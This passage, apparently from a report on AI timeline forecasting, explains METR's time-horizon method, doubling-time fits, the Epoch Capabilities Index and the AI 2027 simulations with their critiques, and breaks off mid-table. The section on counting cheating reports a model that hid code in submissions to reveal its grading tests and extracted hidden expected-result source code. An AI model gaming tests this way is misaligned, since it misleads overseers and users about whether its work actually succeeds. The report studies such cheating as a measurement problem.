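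The institute could fix this for the AGI question by multiplying each panellist's probability of AGI before 2100 by that person's own conditional curve, then merging the resulting curves with a linear pool or a median. It has the individual answers, and *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* already includes an appendix on estimating pooled distributions. Until it publishes such a curve for the 2026 question, 2057 is a reasonable estimate of the experts' overall 50% date, but nobody can tell from the medians alone how close it is to the date the panellists' combined answers would give.

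## Extending a measured trend

The date that comes from extending a trend depends on which years the forecaster fits, which measurement they start from and what level they count as the milestone. With METR's time horizon, the choice of years alone moves the forecast for month-long software tasks from January 2027 to February 2028.

### From human task times to a horizon

The test suite that METR introduced in January 2026 has 228 tasks, which take a person from a second to more than 20 hours. For most of them, METR times contractors who have an average of about five years' experience. It takes the geometric mean of the successful attempts' times for each task, which limits the effect of one very slow attempt. It ignores failed attempts because people often fail for reasons unrelated to the task's length. If it has no usable human time for a task, it relies on an expert's estimate.

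An AI model then tries each task several times, and software marks each attempt as a pass or a fail. As METR (2026) sets out, the probability of success on a task that takes a person time *t* is modelled as

*p* = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(ln *h* − ln *t*))).

The fitting software finds the *h* and β that make the observed passes and failures most likely. When *t* equals *h*, the formula gives 50%, so *h* is the 50% time horizon. The slope β sets how quickly the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. Solving for *p* = 0.8 gives an 80% horizon of *h* × (1/4)^(1/β). Tasks from large families of similar tasks get less weight, so that no single family dominates the fit.

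For Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026, the 50% horizon is 11 hours 59 minutes and the 80% horizon is about 1 hour 10 minutes. These two horizons imply a β of about 0.6 and are enough to draw the whole curve.

| Time a person needs | Predicted success of Opus 4.6 |
| --- | --- |
| 1 minute | 98% |
| 1 hour | 81% |
| 4 hours | 66% |
| 12 hours | 50% |
| 30 hours | 37% |
| 167 hours | 17% |

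No task in the suite is longer than 30 hours, so the last row depends entirely on the assumed shape of the curve.

The final step is to plot the logarithm of each leading model's horizon against its release date and fit a straight line. A straight line on this scale means exponential growth, and its slope gives the doubling time. METR also tried fitting linear growth and hyperbolic growth (which accelerates towards infinity at a fixed date) to its data from 2019 to March 2025, and the exponential fitted much better. An S-shaped curve that levels off would be hard to use, because growth had not yet slowed and small differences in the data would lead to very different ceilings.

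### From 12 hours to a working month

The doubling time depends on the years included in the fit. METR (2026) published results for three windows, using both its old suite of 170 tasks and its new one. The last two columns below apply the new suite's figures to a milestone METR has often used, a 50% horizon of 167 hours, or one working month. Going from 12 hours to 167 hours takes log₂(167 / 12) ≈ 3.8 doublings.

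| Models released since | Doubling time, old suite | Doubling time, new suite | Months from 12 to 167 hours | Date reached |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2019 | 195.8 days | 196.5 days | 24.5 | February 2028 |
| 2023 | 165.3 days | 130.8 days | 16.3 | June 2027 |
| 2024 | 108.9 days | 88.6 days | 11.1 | January 2027 |

These inputs are not fully consistent. The doubling times date from January 2026, before METR corrected a mistake in its fitting software on March 3, while the 12-hour figure includes the correction. A penalty term had been pulling β towards zero, which made the curves too shallow and the horizons of the strongest models too long. The correction lowered recent 50% horizons by up to 20%.

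The mismatch has little effect on the estimated doubling time. A 20% cut removes about a third of a doubling, and at the fastest rate there were about eight doublings between the start of 2024 and January 2026. The doubling time would therefore rise from 89 days to roughly 92. A later METR results file, which the writer Dror Poleg uses for a chart of 26 models up to April 2026, gives a doubling time of about 188 days over the whole period and 129 days since 2023.

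Uncertainty about the starting point affects the forecast more. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours for Opus 4.6's time horizon. At 131 days per doubling, a true horizon of 5.3 hours would reach a working month in November 2027, and one of 66 hours would have reached it in July or August 2026. That range of nearly 16 months is wider than the 13 months between the earliest and latest dates in the table.

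Starting from the fitted line, which uses every model, instead of from the newest reading can reduce this problem, but the forecast then responds more slowly if progress really has sped up. METR's original trend reaches a horizon of one working month in 2030. Starting from Opus 4.6 with much the same doubling time gives February 2028, about two years earlier, because horizons grew faster in 2025 than the long-run trend implied.

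### Which years to fit

Fitting a trend over a long period averages out chance differences between individual models, but it gives weight to years when companies built AI differently. A fit over a short period may reflect the current rate of progress or a few lucky releases. Only 11 of the models measured on the new suite set a record when they appeared. METR's interval for the doubling time since 2023 is 107 to 161 days, and METR gives no interval for the fit since 2024.

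The best reason to favour recent years is that a second measure sped up at around the same time. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, finds that growth in its own capability index became 90% faster in April 2024, and that growth in METR's horizons became 40% faster in October 2024. It notes that the change roughly coincides with the rise of reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Companies were also making more use of reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and is rewarded for success, at roughly the same time. If these methods caused the acceleration, data from 2019 is a poor guide to the present rate. But some of the gain may have come from raising reinforcement learning from a small share of training to a large one, which companies can do only once.

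The choice of tasks also affects the measured rate. When METR changed its task suite, its estimate of the doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 to 131 days, although the two fits covered mostly the same models. Its estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, while its estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55%, so the trend line became steeper. METR thinks the added tasks probably come from a slightly different range of difficulty. The new tasks move the working-month forecast about four months earlier.

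A forecast can change greatly depending on which years are used to estimate the trend, as a forecast by Ajeya Cotra shows. In January 2026, before she joined METR, she forecast the longest 50% horizon that METR would report by the end of the year. The record was then just under five hours, for Claude Opus 4.5. The long-run doubling time implied slightly under 20 hours, but Cotra raised her median to 24 in case the recent rate was faster, with an 80th percentile of about 40. Two weeks later, METR published doubling times that would have implied about 40 hours using the trend since 2023, and about 110 using the trend since 2024. By early March, Cotra considered her forecast much too low, because Opus 4.6 had reached 12 hours two and a half months after Opus 4.5.

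METR published a new set of results on November 20, 2026. The title of the post by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, goes on to warn that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) says the update adds much longer and more open-ended tasks. According to Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, who cites the news outlet The Information, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and the doubling time is about 3.6 months, or 110 days. (Both articles say METR's original chart showed a doubling every four months. The original paper's figure was about seven.)

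If a working week means 40 hours, these second-hand figures allow a rough test of the three windows. Astra came out seven months after Opus 4.6. Starting from 12 hours, the 196-day doubling time gives 25 hours by then, the 131-day one 37 and the 89-day one 62, so the middle window comes closest to 40. Starting from METR's January figure for Opus 4.5, the 131-day doubling time gives 24 hours and the 89-day one 49, so the shortest window comes closest. The long-run rate is too slow in both cases. If the time horizon was 40 hours in September 2026 and doubled every 3.6 months, it would reach a working month in April 2027.

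All these dates depend on the doubling time staying constant. Some forecasters expect superexponential growth, in which each doubling takes less time than the one before, and a straight line can't represent that.

### Too few long tasks

METR needs both tasks a model can do and tasks it can't in order to locate the model's 50% point. The suite has few tasks left that the strongest models can't do. Only 31 of its 228 tasks take a person eight hours or more, and METR has measured human times for five of those. Since May 2026, when it added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, METR has warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with this suite.

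A few tasks can therefore change a model's measured time horizon by hours. About 15% of the tasks are public, and when METR removed them, the horizon of Opus 4.6 fell from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes. Most of the drop came from removing the RE-Bench tasks, including one that Opus 4.6 completed on every attempt and Opus 4.5 had always failed. Anthropic told METR that it hadn't trained on the public tasks, and METR suspects that the drop mainly reflects the influence of a few tasks. If the horizon doubles every 131 days, starting from the lower figure would delay the projected date of a one-working-month horizon by about three months.

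The fit is also oddly sensitive to easy tasks. AI models occasionally fail tasks that take a person a few minutes, and the logistic curve can fit those failures only by becoming shallower, which moves the 50% point to longer tasks. METR tested this by changing all of Opus 4.6's results on tasks under 15 minutes to successes. The model's 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though the altered results were better. Its 80% horizon nearly doubled, to over two hours.

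The human times are also noisy. METR calculates that 80% of individual timed attempts fall within a factor of about three of a task's true length, and 80% of expert estimates within a factor of four. The tasks that look longest are probably shorter than estimated, since a task is more likely to rank among the longest if its length was overestimated. A rough correction for this noise lowers the horizon of Opus 4.6 by 25–40%, though METR stresses that the size of the effect is very uncertain.

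These errors mostly affect the newest models, because the longest tasks now determine their scores. They can therefore distort the doubling time, which an error that affected every model equally would not change. If METR has overestimated the length of the longest tasks, part of the recent acceleration is an artefact. Timothy Lee (2026) wrote in *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance* that nobody could tell from the Opus 4.6 reading whether the apparent speed-up was real. The reported results for Astra make a real acceleration more likely, but they come from different tasks.

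### How to count cheating

In June 2026, the measured time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol depended mainly on how cheating was scored. The model cheated more often than any other public model that METR had tested with its standard set-up. In one case, it hid code in its trial submissions to reveal the tests that would judge its final answer. In another, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected result.

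| Treatment of cheating | 50% horizon | 95% interval | Months to 167 hours at 131 days per doubling |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Count as failure (METR's standard rule) | 11.3 hours | 5–40 hours | 17 |
| Discard the attempt | 71 hours | 13–11,400 hours | 5 |
| Count as success | Over 270 hours | Not given | Already past |

METR (2026) considers none of the three horizons robust. Counting cheating as failure may understate the model's ability, because a model that cheats on a task might also have been able to solve it honestly. Discarding the cheating attempts removes all the data for several of the most informative long tasks, which explains the very wide interval. For forecasting useful work, counting cheating as failure seems right, because an employer who asks for working software gains nothing from a program that passes the tests without working. A forecasting question about time horizons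 should state in its resolution criteria how cheating is counted, because here that rule determines whether the event has already happened or is a year and a half away.

### 50% and 80% reliability

A program that works half the time is useful when someone can easily check the result. Other work requires a higher success rate, which puts the forecast date later. On May 8, 2026, METR's figure for Mythos Preview raised the best 80% horizon to 3 hours 6 minutes, according to the Forecasting Research Institute. A working month at 80% reliability is 5.75 doublings beyond that. At 131 days per doubling, AI would reach it in May 2028, 11 months later than the 50% date from the same window.

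The 80% series also jumps, because METR adds models when it finishes testing them and skips some altogether. The record was 1.5 hours on April 20 and more than doubled in the next 18 days. If the horizon doubles every seven months, starting from the later record moves the projected date for an eight-hour 80% horizon from September 2027 to February 2027.

On METR's curve, the 50% and 80% horizons grow at the same rate, as is usually assumed, only while the curve's slope, β, stays constant. The two horizons also aren't independent measurements. METR explains that a curve with two adjustable numbers can't fit its top and bottom separately, so a model that improves only on the hardest tasks can end up with a lower 80% horizon. Some jobs are worth automating only at success rates above 98%, but to measure a 99% horizon, METR would need about 300 highly varied tasks at each length, almost none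 of them faulty, which is more than its whole current suite contains.

### From software tests to other work

METR's tasks are self-contained, and software can score the answers. Nathan Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, uses METR's own list of differences from real work to argue that the chart is almost no evidence about whether AI will replace large numbers of workers. No task involves coordinating or competing with others, few require careful use of a limited resource, and few punish a single mistake. METR accepts these limits and adds that its human completion times are closer to those of a new hire or freelancer than to those of an employee who already knows the project, so a 167-hour horizon would not mean a month of an experienced engineer's output.

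Witkin's conclusion goes too far, because a measure that gives the wrong level of ability can still be useful for estimating its rate of change. METR found similar exponential trends in other fields, though at very different levels. The 40- to 100-fold gap for visual computer use amounts to 5.3 to 6.6 doublings, or about two years at the 131-day rate if both fields grow equally fast. A forecaster can add that lag to the date forecast for software. The lag may be much longer for physical work, because METR puts Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon for making coffee in the real world at about two minutes.

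Data from inside AI companies now allows a more direct check. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates how often the company's coding agents completed real research tasks without help.

| Human time needed | Success in March 2026 | Success in October 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2–4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4–8 hours | 13% | 35% |

A logistic curve through each month's two figures, with each band treated as one task length (2.8 and 5.7 hours), gives a 50% time horizon of about 50 minutes in March and 2.2 hours in October. This estimate is rough because both values lie outside the measured range or near its edge. By this estimate, the horizon is far shorter than the working week reported for Astra and doubles about every five months. If that rate continued, agents would reach a horizon of one working month on OpenAI's real research tasks in about May 2029, roughly two years later than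 METR's latest reported trend implies.

Ramez Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that the gap between real work and the benchmark forecasts is widening. He says that OpenAI's real-world horizon at 80% success grew far more slowly from June to October than extrapolations of METR's chart predict. The two fitted curves support his claim about 80% success. They give a horizon of about 13 minutes in March and 16 in October, although these estimates extend the curves well below the two-hour tasks that anchor them. At 50% success, the real-world rate is only somewhat slower than the benchmark rate. Researchers may also have given agents harder work as they came to trust them, which would hide some of the agents' improvement.

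Whether an AI succeeds at a task depends as much on the kind of work as on its length. OpenAI's agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but at only 25% of those that involved writing code to run finished models. Newsroom America reports that models did badly on the tasks requiring judgment in METR's November update. METR asked them to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of the results useful. A forecaster interested in the automation of AI research therefore needs separate evidence about judgment, even if AI can complete much longer software tasks.

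### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Epoch AI avoids dependence on one set of tasks by combining dozens of benchmarks into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). The method resembles the scoring of school exams in which pupils sit different papers. Each AI model *m* has a capability *C*, and each benchmark *b* has a difficulty *D* and a slope α. The expected score is

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(*C* − *D*))).

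Epoch estimates all these numbers together from the available results. A model with results on only some of the benchmarks can still get an index score, and Epoch can add new, harder benchmarks as models approach the maximum score on old ones.

Epoch AI estimates that the best score on its index has risen by about 14 or 15 points a year since 2024. The index can place a model on its trend line more precisely than METR's time horizon can. In November 2025, Epoch gave Google's Gemini 3 Pro a score of 154, with an interval of 151.5 to 158.4, which spans less than six months of progress. METR's January 2026 interval for Opus 4.5, also released in November, ran from 170 to 729 minutes, or about nine months of progress if the horizon doubles every 131 days.

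Because the formula works in both directions, a forecaster can turn a projected index score into a prediction for any benchmark in the index. Suppose that on an invented benchmark, models with an index score of 140 get 20% and models with a score of 150 get 50%, which gives a difficulty of 150 and a slope of 0.139. If the best model now has an index score of 150 and the trend is 15 points a year, the best model a year later should score 165 on the index. Its expected score on the benchmark is then 1 / (1 + e^(−0.139 × 15)), or 89%. Extending a straight line through the two results would give 95%, and soon afterwards a score above 100%.

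Cotra took this step in her January forecasts for 2026. She added a year's growth of about 15 points to the top score of 154 and got 169 for December. That corresponds to about 85% on the first three tiers of FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems, but she expected only about 80% because progress tends to slow near a benchmark's ceiling. In September, Epoch gave GPT-6 Astra a score of 167, so her index forecast was on course. Forecasts also need adjusting for faulty questions, because the formula lets every score approach 100%, but a benchmark with as many broken tests as SWE-bench Verified has a practical ceiling well below that.

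The index has no natural unit. A score of 180 has to be converted into scores on particular tests before it means anything, whereas a horizon of 167 hours describes, if imperfectly, a kind of work. No index score marks the arrival of AGI. The index is therefore better suited to forecasting benchmark scores a year or two ahead, and to checking whether progress has sped up, than to predicting when AI will reach a broad capability.

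The newest evidence on that second question is mixed. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* quotes METR's finding that Anthropic's models have climbed that company's version of the index 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. The public index doesn't show a jump of that size. Its best score rose about 16 points a year from Gemini 3 Pro to Astra. The difference may be partly because METR looked at a single company and included models that Anthropic had not released. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports METR's cautions that the index covers tasks that are easy to verify, and that progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make the later rate look faster by comparison. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026)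 discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, so outsiders can't examine much of the case.

The difference between the two rates matters even one year ahead. Suppose the best model scores 20% on a new benchmark with the same slope as the invented one. Next year's best model should score 67% if the index rises by 15 points, and 93% if it rises 1.9 times as fast.

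## Simulating the path from a trend to a date

Simulations that extend METR's trend to a more distant milestone, such as AGI, add assumptions about how capable the AI must be, whether progress will speed up on the way, and what METR's tasks leave out. After critics checked the simulation published with AI 2027, its authors moved one of the main dates by more than two years, mostly to correct faults in the simulation.

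Most of these simulations descend from Ajeya Cotra's 2020 biological anchors report. Cotra used the human brain as an anchor to estimate how much computation it would take to train an AI to match it, then projected how much computation developers could afford each year. She counted better algorithms as extra computing power, and the combined quantity is called effective compute. The forecast date is the year when the supply of effective compute passes the requirement. According to the AI Futures Project, the report's median was 2050 for AI with at least as large an effect as the Industrial Revolution. In 2022, Cotra moved her own median to about 2040. Tom Davidson's later model, which added the effect of AI on AI research, also gave 2040. With newer data on computing power and algorithms, it gives the late 2020s or early 2030s.

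### From a time horizon to a superhuman coder

By 2025, METR's time horizons offered an anchor that didn't depend on comparisons with the brain. Lifland and Jurkovic used them to forecast the superhuman coder, which does an AI company's coding far faster and more cheaply than its engineers. Their simpler method, time-horizon extension, has these inputs:

| Input | Median | 80% range |
| --- | --- | --- |
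| 80% time horizon at the start | 15 minutes | None |
| Horizon required, Lifland | 10 years | 1 month to 1,200 years |
| Horizon required, Jurkovic | 1.5 months | 16 hours to 2 years |
| Doubling time | 4.5 months | 2.5 to 9 months |
| Extra time to make the coder fast and cheap enough | 4 months | 0.5 to 30 months |
| Lead of companies' internal models over public ones | 1.2 months | 0.25 to 6 months |

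The doubling time is a compromise between METR's seven months for 2019–2025 and its 3.5 months for 2024 onwards. Lifland gave a 45% chance to steady exponential growth, 45% to superexponential growth in which each doubling takes 10% less time than the last, and 10% to growth in which each takes 10% longer. Jurkovic's figures were 50%, 40% and 10%.

With Lifland's medians, the horizon has to grow from 15 minutes to 20,000 working hours, which takes log₂(20,000 / 0.25) ≈ 16.3 doublings. At a steady 4.5 months per doubling, this takes 73 months. Adding the four months for speed and cost and subtracting the 1.2-month internal lead gives 76 months, or August 2031. If each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before, the total is about 40 months, or mid-2028.

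The simulation gave much earlier dates, because Lifland and Jurkovic also assumed that AI would speed up the research that improves AI. Let *m* be the speed of algorithmic progress compared with its speed without AI help. Lifland's median for *m* was 1.1 at the start and 8.5 once a superhuman coder exists. If *x* is the share of the journey completed, the code set

*m* = 1.1 × (8.5 / 1.1)^*x*.

Lifland and Jurkovic attributed half of AI progress to algorithms and half to computing power, which AI doesn't speed up in the simulation. The overall speed is therefore (1 + *m*) / 2, and the journey takes this fraction of the time it would take without the speed-up:

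∫₀¹ 2 / (1 + *m*) d*x* ≈ 0.52.

The assumed research speed-up shortens the steady-growth forecast from 76 months to 40, which gives August 2028, and the superexponential forecast from 40 months to 21, which gives about the end of 2026. Both dates are within about a month of those the AI Futures Project reports for the simulation with every input at its median. The speed-up brings the steady-growth forecast forward by three years, although nobody had measured how much a superhuman coder would speed up research.

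A single run with median inputs gives one date, so forecasters get a probability distribution by running the simulation thousands of times with randomly drawn inputs. Most inputs are drawn from lognormal distributions, which are symmetrical on a logarithmic scale, so the median is the geometric mean of the two ends of the range. Lifland's range for the required horizon runs from 1 to 14,400 months, which gives a median of √(1 × 14,400) = 120 months, or 10 years. That range covers 13.8 doublings, which would take more than five years at 4.5 months each. His median date for the superhuman coder was August 2027, with an 80% range from October 2025 to 2039.

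### Counting the gaps beyond a benchmark

Lifland put more weight on a second method, benchmarks-and-gaps. It starts from the date when AI masters RE-Bench, the set of AI-research engineering tasks, and adds the time needed to acquire each ability that RE-Bench doesn't test. Lifland, Jurkovic and professional forecasters from the company FutureSearch estimated these times in months of progress at the 2024 rate.

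| Ability still missing | Lifland | Jurkovic | FutureSearch |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Tasks that take a person about a month | 18 | 16 | 12.7 |
| Large codebases | 3 | 3 | 11 |
| Vague instructions and no ready-made tests | 6 | 3 | 18.3 |
| Several connected projects | 1.4 | 1.2 | 2 |
| Skills specific to AI companies | 1.7 | 0.4 | 2.4 |
| Required speed and cost | 6.9 | 6 | 13.5 |
| Anything else | 5.5 | 3 | 14.7 |
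| Sum of the medians | 42.5 | 32.6 | 74.6 |

FutureSearch's total is 32 months longer than Lifland's, and more than a third of the difference comes from work without ready-made tests. FutureSearch pointed out that AI agents checked their RE-Bench scores 25 to 37 times an hour, compared with 3.4 times for human experts. An agent that depends on constant scoring may do badly when nobody can score its work. Jurkovic compared METR's messier tasks with its tidier ones and found that the best success rates on the messier ones lagged by 7 to 15 months. His median estimate is much lower, at three months, because he expected an AI that could already handle month-long tasks and large codebases to have closed much of the gap.

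*Comments on AI 2027*, a critique on the forum LessWrong, objects that forecasters keep discovering new gaps once AI has crossed the ones they listed. A reply says that earlier benchmarks were more obviously far from superhuman coding, but accepts that the warning applies. The "anything else" row makes some allowance for unknown gaps, but its size is a guess, with estimates ranging from 3 to almost 15 months.

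The method's starting date also depends less on data than it appears to. Lifland and Jurkovic fitted an S-shaped curve to past RE-Bench scores, which reached their target of 1.5 during 2026. But titotal read the code and found that it used a range typed in by each forecaster, not the curve. Lifland's range ran from September 2025 to January 2031. The curve depended on an assumed maximum score of about 2.0, and with a maximum of 1.4 it would never have reached the target. The modellers said that the curve had informed their ranges, and later dropped RE-Bench from their forecasts.

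This method gave medians of 2028 for Lifland, 2027 for Jurkovic and 2032 for FutureSearch. All three then adjusted their medians by judgment, Lifland to 2030, Jurkovic to 2028 and FutureSearch to 2033. According to *Superhuman Coding in AI 2027*, FutureSearch added about a year mainly because governments might intervene, a war or a lawsuit might hold companies back, and companies might not make superhuman coders their top priority. The simulation had assumed no deliberate slowdown or large catastrophe, so part of the adjustment turns a conditional forecast into an unconditional one.

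### When each doubling takes less time

The fiercest dispute about the simulation concerns superexponential growth. Suppose the first doubling takes *T* days, and each later one takes a fraction *r* of the time of the one before. Then *n* doublings take

*T* + *Tr* + *Tr*² + … + *Tr*^(*n* − 1) = *T*(1 − *r*^*n*) / (1 − *r*).

If *r* is less than 1, *r*^*n* shrinks towards zero as *n* grows, and the total never exceeds *T* / (1 − *r*). METR's figure for models since 2023 is 131 days per doubling. If the first doubling takes that long and *r* = 0.9, infinitely many doublings finish within 1,310 days. The table starts from Claude Opus 4.6's 50% horizon of 12 hours in February 2026.

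| Doublings | 50% horizon | Date with steady growth | Date if each takes 10% less time |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5 | 384 hours | November 2027 | July 2027 |
| 10 | About 6 working years | September 2029 | June 2028 |
| 20 | About 6,300 working years | April 2033 | April 2029 |
| Infinitely many | Infinite | Never | September 2029 |

The time to reach an infinite horizon, *T* / (1 − *r*), doesn't depend on the starting horizon. titotal objects that a curve starting from one nanosecond therefore reaches infinity on the same day as one starting from 15 minutes. A Reddit user changed the starting horizon in the AI 2027 code from 15 minutes to 15 nanoseconds, and the median only moved to 2035. The change adds nearly 36 doublings, which would take more than 13 years at a steady 4.5 months each.

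The modellers replied that the ease of a doubling depends on how capable AI already is, so anyone who lowers the starting horizon should also lengthen the first doubling. If 131 days is right for an AI with a 12-hour horizon, an AI with a 45-minute horizon is four doublings behind and should need 131 / 0.9⁴ ≈ 200 days for its next one. The limit then moves from 1,310 days to almost 2,000. This answers the nanosecond example, but the date still depends heavily on *r*. Starting from Opus 4.6, the 10% reduction used in the April 2025 simulation puts the infinite horizon in September 2029, the 15% used in a published graph puts it in June 2028, and the 8% median that Lifland later preferred puts it in July 2030. The April simulation used 10% in every superexponential run, so its range of dates did not include this uncertainty.

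There are two main arguments for expecting the doublings to get easier. The first is that an AI that beats people at tasks of every length would have an infinite time horizon, which steady exponential growth can't reach in a finite time. The second is that long tasks depend on general skills, such as planning and noticing mistakes, which carry over from one long task to another. If each doubling takes 90% as long as the one before (*r* = 0.9), going from one working month to two takes about 63% as long as going from one day to two. titotal doubts that doublings will get easier, because AI models learn from examples and there are far fewer examples of year-long projects than of short tasks.

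Even if the first argument is right, it only shows that the curve must bend upwards eventually. Lifland guesses, from his experience of coding, that doublings become substantially easier somewhere between tasks that take weeks and tasks that take months. The METR data he had in 2025 contained no AI with a horizon that long, so he couldn't use it to test his guess.

Past data can't settle the question either. titotal fitted two accelerating curves, each with three adjustable numbers, to METR's 11 data points, and they matched about equally well. By 2030, one reached an infinite horizon and the other a horizon of only a few months. titotal also drew six curves with different stories behind them, without endorsing any, and their dates for the superhuman coder ran from mid-2026 to never. Two of the six put the 80% horizon above Jurkovic's 1.5 months by mid-2026. METR's best figure in May 2026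 was about three hours, so those two were far too fast.

The same figure barely helps distinguish between Lifland and Jurkovic's curves. Starting from 15 minutes in April 2025, a steady 4.5-month doubling time gives 1.9 hours by May 2026, and the superexponential version gives 2.4 hours, leaving out any research speed-up. These predictions differ by about a quarter, much less than METR's measurement error of a factor of two. The actual record was higher than both predictions.

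### Faults in the AI 2027 simulation

One way to test a simulation is to run it backwards and check that it roughly reproduces what has already happened. When titotal did this, *m* for 2022 was about 0.6, which would mean AI tools were slowing research down, whereas Jurkovic himself had estimated that the tools of 2022–2024 sped up algorithmic progress by 3–30%. With the speed-up included, the superexponential curve also fitted METR's past horizons badly.

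The modellers traced much of the problem to a bug. Lifland had meant to apply the interpolation formula only to the part of *m* above 1. Halfway to a superhuman coder, *m* should have been 1 + √(0.1 × 7.5) = 1.87, but the code gave √(1.1 × 8.5) = 3.06. With the intended formula, reaching a superhuman coder takes 65% of the unassisted time instead of 52%, so 76 months shrink to about 50 instead of 40. The modellers found that the correction alone delayed the median by nine months. It also made the superexponential curve fit past data much better, though they admitted that this was partly luck, since they hadn't tested the fit before publishing. But the steady-growth curve fitted the earliest data points worse than before.

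titotal also showed that a widely shared graph of AI 2027's predicted time horizons didn't come from the simulation. The graph left out GPT-2 and GPT-3, and its first version showed Claude 3.7 Sonnet at 30 minutes instead of 15. The modellers apologised, and later found that the graph's own formula was wrong as well. They argued that it had understated their case, because the simulation's typical runs rose more slowly in 2025, so new results would have looked even further ahead of the forecast. That may be true, but people who checked new AI models against the graph were not testing the simulation.

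Another critic, Peter Johnson, prompted a revision in May 2025 that moved Lifland's median under the time-horizon method from August 2027 to February 2029. The largest change accounted for diminishing returns in research and added 13 months. Each doubling of total research effort now produces the same amount of progress, so a permanent speed-up in researchers' work no longer speeds up progress by the same factor forever. Correcting the interpolation as well moved the median to November 2029. The chance of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 fell from about 55% to about 30%.

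### The AI Futures Model

In December 2025, the AI Futures Project replaced both methods with a single simulation, the AI Futures Model. The forecaster still uses METR's trend to set the level of effective compute needed to automate coding, and can add a gap for abilities that METR doesn't test. The simulation then tracks the inputs to AI research, including labour, computing power for experiments and "research taste", the skill of choosing good experiments and learning from them. Research taste matters most after the automated coder arrives, when the choice and cost of experiments limit progress more than writing code does.

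With Lifland's median inputs and superexponential growth, the old time-horizon method gave January 2027 for a superhuman coder. The new simulation gives December 2031. The modellers attribute the five-year difference to these changes:

| Change | Approximate delay |
| --- | --- |
| AI speeds up research less before the superhuman coder arrives | 2 years |
| Slower growth in computing power and research staff | 1 year |
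| Experiments limited by computing power as well as labour | 1 year |
| Updated inputs, mainly for the time horizon | 1 year |

New measurements accounted for only 0.6 years of the delay, because the 80% time horizon had grown more slowly than Lifland's earlier inputs predicted. Nearly all the rest came from changes in how the modellers represented research and its inputs.

The assumption of superexponential growth still affected the forecast just as much. When Daniel Kokotajlo switched his version to steady exponential growth and changed nothing else, his date for the automated coder moved from 2029 to 2034. Steady growth with a doubling time of about four months gave 2030. He doubted that the recent speed-up was the start of a superexponential trend, because progress on other benchmarks had sped up too and companies couldn't keep expanding reinforcement learning at the same pace.

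Lifland and Kokotajlo both adjusted the simulation's results by judgment. Lifland moved his median for the automated coder from late 2030 to mid-2032, because the simulation might contain unknown mistakes and because a shortage of training data might slow progress. He also moved his 90% date from 2062 to 2085. Kokotajlo kept his median but widened his range in both directions. His intuition favoured earlier dates, but he decided to trust the simulation more.

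### Productivity and revenue as anchors

In April 2026, Kokotajlo moved his median for the automated coder earlier, to mid-2028, partly because he cut the required time horizon from three years to one. This shows a weakness of anchoring forecasts to time horizons, since nobody knows which horizon corresponds to automated coding.

The *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, published in August 2026, therefore adds coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers at AI companies. In its simplest form, the method extends the growth of uplift minus 1, the part that AI contributes. If uplift is now *u*, the automated coder needs *U*, and the doubling time is *D*, the wait is

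*D* × log₂[(*U* − 1) / (*u* − 1)].

Kokotajlo's median estimates are *u* = 2, *U* = 20 and *D* = 5 months. These give a wait of 5 × log₂(19) ≈ 21 months, which leads to a date of May 2028.

| Changed input | Automated coder |
| --- | --- |
| Required uplift of 32 instead of 20 | September 2028 |
| Doubling time of 3.5 months instead of 5 | November 2027 |
| Present uplift of 4 instead of 2 | September 2027 |
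| Present uplift of 1.04 instead of 2 | April 2030 |

The required level matters much less for uplift than for time horizons, but current uplift is hard to measure. Anthropic's staff put their uplift at about 4 in an April 2026 survey, up from 1.25 seven months earlier. A METR study found 1.04 to 1.2, and METR thinks this is too low because developers who expected AI to help were less likely to take part. With these estimates, the forecast date for the automated coder ranges from September 2027 to April 2030, so better measurements of uplift would improve the forecast more than further work on the simulation's equations.

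The August update also uses the leading AI company's revenue as an anchor. Revenue has grown tenfold for every 15 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index. The modellers extend that relationship and guess how much revenue a company would have when it first automates coding. They expect revenue growth to slow, and use a current rate of five to seven times a year, although Anthropic's revenue has grown tenfold a year for several years.

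Kokotajlo got almost the same date from time horizons, uplift and revenue, which made him somewhat more confident in it. This agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between three independent estimates, because the same simulated growth in effective compute drives all three and he chose the inputs to each. The update acknowledges that its authors may have been subconsciously biased towards their existing views, and that Lifland had seen the simple uplift method's results before he set his uplift inputs. Brendan Halstead, who published his own forecast for the first time, thought the simulation was overconfident. He lowered its probability of an automated coder by January 2030 from 70% to 60%, and its probability of one by January 2035 from nearly 90% to 80%.

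Overall, the August forecasts are only slightly earlier than the previous ones. In the previous set, the modellers did not consistently apply their condition that development is as fast as feasible, so small differences between the two sets may not mean they changed their minds about AI.

### How far to trust an explicit model

The simulations also affected their authors' wider forecasts. AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026) lists successive median forecasts for AGI, which here means AI at least as good as top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. Some older entries were reconstructed from forecasts of similar events.

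| Forecast made in | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
| --- | --- | --- |
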